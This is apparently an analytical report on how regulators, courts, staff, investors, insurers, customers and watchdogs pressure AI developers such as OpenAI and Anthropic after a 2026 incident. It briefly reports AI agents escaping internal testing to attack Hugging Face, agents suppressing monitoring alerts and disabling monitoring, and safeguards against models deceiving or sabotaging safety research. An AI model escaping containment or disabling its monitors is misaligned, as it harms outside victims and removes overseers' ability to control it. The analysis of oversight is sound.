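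| Experts | The nonprofit pays for experts whom the attorney general hires to review those transactions | The payment does not cover experts who would examine AI systems |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court decides them, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent | The text sets no penalty for a breach |

These commitments are binding, and nobody else had obtained anything like them from a frontier developer. Not For Private Gain still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but judged the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It also pointed out that the attorneys general could now step in if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, because the committee's members owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission.

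Most of the doubts concern the people who must use these powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Not For Private Gain raises concerns about directors with two loyalties. It also points out that the nonprofit receives extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed even though it is responsible for caution.

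OpenAI met the requirement on directors about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company harshly, this brought the number of directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board to two out of 11. The website calls that the bare minimum, which it is, but it is also what the attorneys general had negotiated.

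The Hugging Face attack was a harder test of the terms. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents escaped during internal testing. Its wider authority to oversee how OpenAI develops models covers testing, but its members are part-time directors who can act only on what they learn in time.

The attorneys general had also used up much of their leverage. Once they had agreed not to object, they could not withhold approval again until OpenAI proposed another big change. Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI gave him accurate information and left out no material facts. Otherwise, both offices had only the powers they have over any company. Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

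### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The states first responded to the attack with a letter. In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter was not legally binding, but the signatories added that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws that they enforce.

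California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, then issued a subpoena about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) and the OpenAI Group (the company) in San Francisco Superior Court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

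Bonta's suit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large, and violations of the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He could have brought such claims against any developer operating in California, so the terms he negotiated in 2025 do not seem to have been essential to the suit.

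Public nuisance claims against whole industries have had mixed results in California courts. Three paint manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million in 2019 after an appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment over lead paint. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers. Bonta can point to a specific attack on a specific victim, but he also has to show a danger to the public, and much of that danger lies in what future models might do.

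OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found in its own models. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published after the attack and said the company would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

The dispute over documents matters as much as the legal theory. Bonta says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If he is right, the attorney general's office did not get the facts through either a year of regular meetings or a legal demand. OpenAI disputes his general account, and companies often contest how much a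 subpoena covers.

A lawsuit makes it harder to withhold information, because each side has to hand over relevant evidence under a judge's supervision. *OpenAI Report Card* recounts that discovery in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman revealed the personal stakes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders held in companies doing business with OpenAI. But discovery is slow. Bonta's case was less than a week old when he described it to his newsletter readers on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and a final judgment may be years away.

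The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, confirmed its probe of the industry on 30 September and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy materials, and plans to take testimony from top executives. When Keith (2026) described the inquiry in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

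Laws against deception sometimes let an attorney general enforce voluntary commitments that carry no penalty of their own. A developer that advertises safety practices and does not follow them may have misled its customers, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI did this with its statements on safety and security. The drawback is that careful company lawyers will make later promises vaguer.

The FTC's inquiry may also affect evaluators. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it extends to METR. If a federal agency can demand an evaluator's files, a developer has to consider that confidential material it shares with the evaluator could reach the agency, however honest the evaluator's staff are.

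Congress could replace much of this ad hoc arrangement with a legal duty. In late October 2026 it was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general had already urged Congress to regulate the largest developers. A federal duty was still a proposal when Amodei published his principles for legislation on 30 November.

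Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave the group $25 million. OpenAI says the donation was personal. Some candidates the group supports want a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI, which would take away powers that state legislators and attorneys general now have.

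### What corporate monitors have achieved

If Bonta wins or settles, someone will have to check that OpenAI complies with the judgment or settlement. American courts and prosecutors often use a monitor for this, an outsider who works inside the company at the company's expense and reports on whether it is complying. A monitor resembles an embedded evaluator, except that the company cannot dismiss a monitor.

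HSBC, a British bank, had one of the best-known monitors. In 2012 it admitted to failures in its controls against money laundering, which had allowed Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers to move at least $881 million through it. It paid $1.9 billion and entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge and drop it at the end if the company has kept to the agreement. Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, became the monitor. The charge stayed in place for all five years, so the pressure on the bank did not fade with the news coverage, as it might after an ordinary scandal.

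HSBC hired thousands of compliance staff, but in 2015 the Justice Department told the court that Cherkasky thought the bank's progress was too slow. Prosecutors dropped the charge in December 2017. Three years later, journalists working on the FinCEN Files, a leak of banks' reports to the US Treasury, found that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014 after learning of the fraud. Cherkasky was already monitoring the bank for much of that time. The bank's controls probably improved under him, but his presence did not stop the misconduct, and no one can know how HSBC would have behaved without him.

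The public saw very little of what HSBC's monitor found. Hubert Moore, a customer in a dispute with the bank over his mortgage, asked the court to release one of the monitor's reports, which was about a thousand pages long. Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version in 2016. HSBC and the Justice Department objected that bank employees would speak less freely to a monitor whose reports became public, and that criminals would learn where the bank's controls were weak.

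In 2017, in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA*, the federal appeals court in New York agreed to keep the monitor's report secret, though for a different reason. The monitor reported to the prosecutors, and the judge had no continuing role in supervising their agreement with the bank, so the report played no part in the court's work and the public had no right to read it. A reporter also sought the report under freedom of information law, and in 2024 the appeals court in Washington told a lower court to examine more closely what harm disclosure would do.

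In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to fix e-book prices, and she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor its compliance for two years. Apple disputed his fees and his requests to interview executives, and tried to have him removed. Because he answered to the court, his reports went on the public record. In 2015 the Justice Department was satisfied with Apple's antitrust programme and recommended ending the monitorship, though it complained that Apple had cooperated little.

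The comparison suggests that Bonta should care about the form of any settlement, because reports that a monitor files with a judge give the public a claim to read them, while private reports to the attorney general's office may not. It is harder to say whether monitors work in general. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its deferred prosecution agreements were effective.

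### Whether states make good brokers

One objection to relying on governments is that they want other things from the companies. Bonta's 2025 terms included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, as well as terms on safety. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Such interests give officials reasons to be lenient. Bonta, a Democrat, sued anyway, and the fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI in August all had Republican attorneys general. State officials of both parties evidently saw something to gain from confronting the company.

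Federal policy has been less steady. President Biden brokered voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and that October he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, then brokered a new set of voluntary commitments in 2026. A developer that dislikes a federal demand can reasonably hope the next administration will drop it. This is a good reason to use written agreements that outlast their negotiators, such as California's memorandum, which OpenAI cannot end without the state's consent.

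A shortage of expertise is the easiest to fix, because a state can hire experts. Delaware hired Moelis to advise on the finances, and the testing institutes show that governments can recruit people who understand the models. States' reliance on what companies disclose is a more awkward problem. Bonta's case rests partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If states have no inspectors of their own and build their cases from such disclosures, they will find it easiest to bring cases against the most candid companies.

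Unlike governments and courts, evaluators and campaigners cannot compel anyone, which mostly answers these objections. METR could not have kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the business, and no campaign group could have obtained a safety committee with a legally enforceable right to halt releases. But compulsion is slow, and Bonta's subpoenas, by his own account, produced very little.

The more successful cases suggest that a state does best when it sets the penalties and leaves the rest to people who know more and have fewer political interests. The Commission did this when it had independent chairs draft the Code but kept the power to impose fines. Illinois similarly requires audits by outside auditors, and California's new laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. The White House has recruited the companies and set dates for them, but so far it has set no penalty.

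## Employees, investors, insurers and customers

OpenAI's engineers already know much of what Bonta has been trying to learn by subpoena. The company needs them to train its models, and it needs money from investors and customers to pay them. Unlike METR, all of these groups can withhold something a developer needs. But they also depend on the developer for wages, returns or working software, and their interests don't always match the public's.

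### The staff revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman got his job back five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

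Few outsiders will ever have this much leverage. A developer whose staff have walked out is left with some computers and a set of models that rivals will soon overtake, so L was close to the value of the whole company. Because 95 percent of the staff had signed, nobody had to guess at p either. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI without getting a direct say in its governance, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Its job offer did more than a vote might have done. OpenAI later gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

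The staff used their leverage to overturn a decision by the board, which was supposed to hold the company to its mission. They had their own reasons, since the board had barely explained itself and OpenAI had been about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. They also knew much less than the directors did. Later reporting suggested that the board had acted because it believed Altman had misled its members, for instance about whether one director wanted another removed.

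Several people known for their concern about safety apparently did not sign, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, although Leike did call on the board to resign. By May 2024 all three had left, along with five others whom Transformer counted as safety-minded. Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise the company freely. A threat to leave works when nearly everyone makes it, but when a minority leaves over safety, the company loses some good researchers and its internal critics.

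### What 1,200 signatures asked for

Large numbers of staff, this time from rival companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They feared slowing down alone, a familiar worry about companies that they extended to countries.

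The AI workers who signed did not ask their employers for anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories. He said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, including DeepMind. Senior people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed at a much higher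 rate. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, xAI.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The endorsement was generous but demanded little of them, since the signatories had asked for a government programme that would place no burden on the companies until it existed and would then bind their rivals too. In the rule's terms, the staff were asking Washington to remove k. A petition signed by the chief executive is also hard to describe as pressure on management.

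Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a far more drastic halt, complained that the wording was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft, but thought the softness had brought in the signatures. They are probably both right. However, a statement vague enough for Amodei to sign gives his staff nothing specific to hold him to. It did give everyone a shared word, which Amodei used in the title of his essay six weeks later. The statement has been less successful with its addressee, since President Trump has come out strongly against pacing.

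On launch day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names from a statement that their own employers were endorsing. Some may simply dislike publicity, and one well-known OpenAI employee signed under his online pseudonym because the organisers thought it was cooler. Others may have doubted that their company's endorsement would protect them afterwards.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

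About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to it. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and gave their own accounts on X.

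Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

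Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said it fired the three because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in a staff memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no further specifics.

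Outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI was justified in dismissing the three safety researchers. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who hands over secrets without permission, even to an evaluator it trusts, and it has legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case. Mowshowitz acknowledges this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but leans towards the researchers because of OpenAI's history. That history includes the 2024 dismissal of Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

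The dismissal damages oversight even if OpenAI had a good reason for it. Evaluators need engineers to tell them which logs matter and what an odd result means. Engineers at OpenAI now know that the company's main contact with METR lost his job over how he talked to METR, but not which of his conversations crossed the line. Because OpenAI has not explained its decision, the remaining staff learn to say less. The three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear written rules would take OpenAI little effort, and would help even if the October dismissal was entirely justified.

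Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It didn't, and METR was one of the four assessors that signed in November. But Mowshowitz records that Apollo, another of the four, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Assessors also had fewer safety teams to talk to. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the preparedness team was the third safety group that OpenAI had taken apart. Even with a signed contract, an evaluator can find that the people who understood the question have moved to other jobs.

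### Shareholder proposals

Investors' influence is easier to measure than employees' because companies count their votes. A shareholder in a listed company can usually put a proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting. In the United States most such proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote. A large vote in favor embarrasses the directors and warns them that shareholders may vote against them next.

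Shareholder proposals about AI have drawn substantial support where ordinary shareholders hold the votes. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. Both proposals failed, with about 37 percent of the vote at Apple and about 43 percent at Netflix, but that much support is hard for a board to ignore.

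When founders hold many of the votes, the overall result can understate support among other shareholders. In June 2026 a Canadian shareholder group, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asked Shopify to pledge that its use of AI would respect human rights. The board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem", and 86 percent of the votes went against it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). The group estimated that about 27 percent of independent shareholders had been in favour. If no insider voted for the proposal, these figures imply that insiders cast nearly half of the votes.

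Meta and Alphabet, the listed parents of two frontier developers, have similar share structures. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, describes investors with $1.15 trillion under management who were pressing Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. That sum covers everything those investors manage, not just their stake in Alphabet. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a nonprofit that filed climate proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, told Exame (*Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima*, 2026) that the campaign aimed less to win a given share of the vote than to let investors signal their concern.

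Shareholder proposals have become a weaker way for investors to send such signals. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether they would object. For the 2026 season the staff largely stopped answering. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 to about 789 and that only around 7 percent of the proposals that went to a vote won a majority, nearly all of them on corporate governance. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) puts average support at 27.9 percent, up on recent years. That may not mean shareholders have become more supportive, because the weakest proposals may be the first to go when fewer reach the ballot.

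Shareholders also ask about money more than about inspection. For Amazon's 2027 meeting, SOC Investment Group (2026) proposes a report on the returns from the company's data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI laboratories, and notes that Amazon's shares fell 7 percent after it spent more than analysts expected. An investor who wants Amazon to spend less on AI may slow its development slightly without meaning to, but will also want quick returns on the money already spent, which a delayed release doesn't help.

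### What happens when investors talk privately

Investors exert much of their influence without a vote. MÉDAC, a Quebec investor group, urged 14 Canadian companies to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct. Shareholders at nine of them voted the proposal down, but MÉDAC withdrew it at others, including Power Corporation, after discussions with the companies.

The best evidence on private talks comes from *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. It uses the internal records of one large asset manager, which approached 613 American listed companies about environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The records covered 2,152 engagements, each a series of letters, calls and meetings on one issue. The manager got what it wanted in 18 percent of them. Abnormal returns, meaning the difference between how a company's shares did and what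 one would expect from comparable shares, averaged about 2 percent in the year after the first contact. They were about 7 percent where the engagement succeeded and close to zero where it failed.

This is encouraging for fund managers, since shareholders seem to have lost nothing from the requests, even when the company refused. It also fits the finding that the manager succeeded more often with companies that had a reputation to protect and the means to make the change.

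An outsider can learn almost nothing about safety from the 7 percent abnormal return that Dimson and his colleagues found when companies met an investment manager's requests. They measured what shareholders gained, and a developer that skipped a month of testing might also produce a high abnormal return. Harm to people who own no shares affects the share price only if somebody later makes the company pay for it. The manager's requests might also have been modest. The 7 percent may overstate how much the requests achieved, because companies probably agree most readily to changes that would have been profitable anyway. Unlike Meta, most of these companies were not controlled by a founder.

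### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, noted its listing the following month. OpenAI was also preparing an offering. A listed developer has to publish more about itself, and American securities law lets investors sue over a registration statement that was materially false when the company issued it. Some of Anthropic's descriptions of its safety practices therefore have a legal weight that a blog post lacks, although a later change of plan would not make them false.

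Investors will find it much harder to tell Anthropic what to do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the structure:

| Who | What they can vote on |
|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including some of the directors |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes the majority of the board |
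| Ordinary public shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9 percent |
| Strategic business partners | Mostly hold shares with no vote |
| Employees other than the founders | Their special shares vote only on certain limited matters |

The founders' votes also count on shareholder proposals, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out, so no proposal can pass if they oppose it. If 27 percent of Anthropic's other voting shareholders supported a demand for outside inspection, as at Shopify, the announced support would be about 13 percent, and the founders would face even less pressure than Shopify's board did.

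The same protection stops investors from pushing the other way, so a fund that thought embedded evaluators were a waste of money could not vote them out. The listing therefore leaves control of oversight roughly where it was, with the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust would act as a safety body, and reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic will find it harder to explain a pause to investors after telling them this.

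A stock market listing may do more for employees than for shareholders. Staff at a private company often have most of their wealth in shares they can't easily sell, which gives them a strong reason to stay quiet. Once they can sell, they have less to lose by leaving or speaking up. But a high share price also gives employees with unvested stock a new reason to wait until it vests.

### Insurers

An insurer has more reason than most to want to know what goes on inside a company, because it pays when things go wrong. It can refuse cover, exclude certain losses from the policy, or charge less to a customer that passes an inspection.

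So far insurers have mostly chosen to exclude AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies. Verisk, which writes the standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An Aon executive told the newspaper that insurers can absorb one company's very large loss, but not ten thousand losses at once from a fault in an AI system that everybody uses.

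A few firms instead sell insurance tied to audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose founders include a former Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, publishes a standard for AI agents, has auditors test products against it and offers insurance to companies that pass. If a company wants $50 million of cover and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at 4 percent, the insurer expects to lose $2 million a year and must charge more than that. If a good audit lowers the estimate to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $500,000, and the customer can save up to about $1.5 million a year by agreeing to the audit. This saving is Baron and Diermeier's reward r, which the insurer, unusually, has a commercial reason to offer.

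The scheme suits a business that deploys a chatbot better than the company that trained the model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and a $300 million claim would take less than a quarter of one percent of that. It has little need for a policy of that size, and so little reason to accept an insurer's conditions. An insurer also has little reason to study a catastrophe that would cost a thousand times more than the policy pays out.

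Insurers could ask more of AI developers if developers had to buy insurance, as nuclear operators do, but US federal law doesn't require this. For now, insurers can probably best influence a frontier developer through its business customers, who may start asking the developer for evidence of safety when their own insurers ask them for it.

### Customers who want more, and one who wanted less

Large customers already bargain over contract terms and usually get the ones they want. A bank or hospital will want promises about who can see its data, how reliable the service is and who pays if the output infringes copyright. Developers also seek certificates that reassure buyers, such as the one Anthropic obtained in January 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers a company's management processes and does not test what a model might do. Customers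 reasonably protect themselves, but someone whose network a runaway agent breaks into is not usually a party to the contract.

The law can require customers to demand more oversight. Since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to write audit rights into their contracts for technology that supports critical functions. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must all be able to inspect the supplier. Rival developers face the same clause, so accepting it doesn't put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. However, the audit covers only the service the bank buys and wouldn't normally reach a model still in training.

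In the largest customer dispute of 2026, the customer wanted fewer restrictions on a developer's models. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic held to its refusal, the department designated it a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

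The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The label was a bigger threat because it could scare off other customers that also sell to the military. In the rule's terms, it let the Pentagon raise L without spending anything. The Pentagon could also point to OpenAI and Google, which were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. A customer with that much influence can push a developer to loosen its limits as well as tighten them.

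Employees at rival companies tried to stop their employers from offering the Pentagon an alternative to Anthropic. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures from Google and OpenAI employees on a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and the total later approached 1,000. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, then added wording on domestic surveillance after heavy criticism. Consumers also took sides, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Pressure from staff and users probably had some effect on the terms, but it came too late to stop the deal.

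Anthropic's limits were its own policy, and nobody outside the company had a right to enforce them. If it had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, the people those limits protected from surveillance might never have found out, and they would have had no contract to sue under.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

Employees know the most and run the greatest personal risk when they act for outsiders. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They doubted that companies could fix this themselves, writing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI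 safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the complaint. If an employee who works on serious safety risks reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, a frontier developer may not punish them for it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard might have forced OpenAI to give a fuller explanation than it did in October.

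But SB 53 covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. METR is none of these. The warnings Korbak says he gave inside OpenAI might qualify if they met the test of danger, while his conversations with METR probably would not. If a developer goes public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report suspected securities fraud to the government or a supervisor.

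These laws protect employees who act as witnesses, but do much less for those who act as go-betweens and regularly explain the company to evaluators. Embedded evaluation depends on that explaining. Employees can press for outsiders in large numbers, and one employee can testify for them at some risk, but employees can't safely negotiate for them without the company's permission.

Congress may strengthen the protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees tentative signs that protection for AI staff could win majorities large enough to override a presidential veto. Grassley's bill also concentrates on reports to officials, Congress and supervisors, so an engineer who wants to speak to an evaluator would still need the evaluator's contract with the company to permit it.

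## Campaign groups and public watchdogs

Campaign groups rarely see anything an AI developer has not published, so they work from the public record. They compare what the developer promised with what it did, grade companies, organise letters and protests, and take their findings to officials who can open an investigation. Because they have no labour, money or custom to withhold from the developer, they seldom inflict the loss L themselves. Their campaigns raise p, the chance that a regulator, a court or a large customer will cause that loss.

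### Grading the companies

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven volunteer experts grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and a survey that each company can answer. The institute then averages their grades. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies.

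| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | One of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Restore its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Stop leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Appoint an executive risk officer |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Strengthen protection for whistleblowers |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Publish a full safety framework |
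| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Publish a whistleblower policy |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Publish a full safety framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Publish a full safety framework |

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments. Their only penalty for not publishing one seems to have been a low grade.

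Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That is a fair objection to some of the criteria, since a developer can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published how it governs itself. These four companies also had the lowest scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores somewhat, but reputational pressure seems to have the least effect on the companies that most need it.

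It is hard to find a change that the Future of Life Institute's index caused. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute noted that Meta and four other developers were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic still kept its C+ grade and first place. Better work in other areas may have made up for the change to its pledge, but the ranking alone did not show that change.

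The detail behind the grades may be more useful than the grades. The panel's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The advice to OpenAI was to assess the risks of internal use before deploying models widely inside the company, not afterwards. Following it might not have prevented the attack, which began in a test, but an attorney general or an investor can now ask OpenAI what it did with the advice.

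### Holding OpenAI to its own documents

The Midas Project, a small watchdog nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, usually focuses on one company's promise at a time. In May 2025 it drew attention to xAI's overdue safety framework. xAI published the framework three months later, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that same month and may have been the bigger reason.

California's SB 53 gave the work of watchdogs more force, because since January 2026 a large developer that breaks its own framework has risked a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Watchdogs can accuse a developer of a violation, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

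The Midas Project made its first accusation under the law within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure how independently a model could work. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

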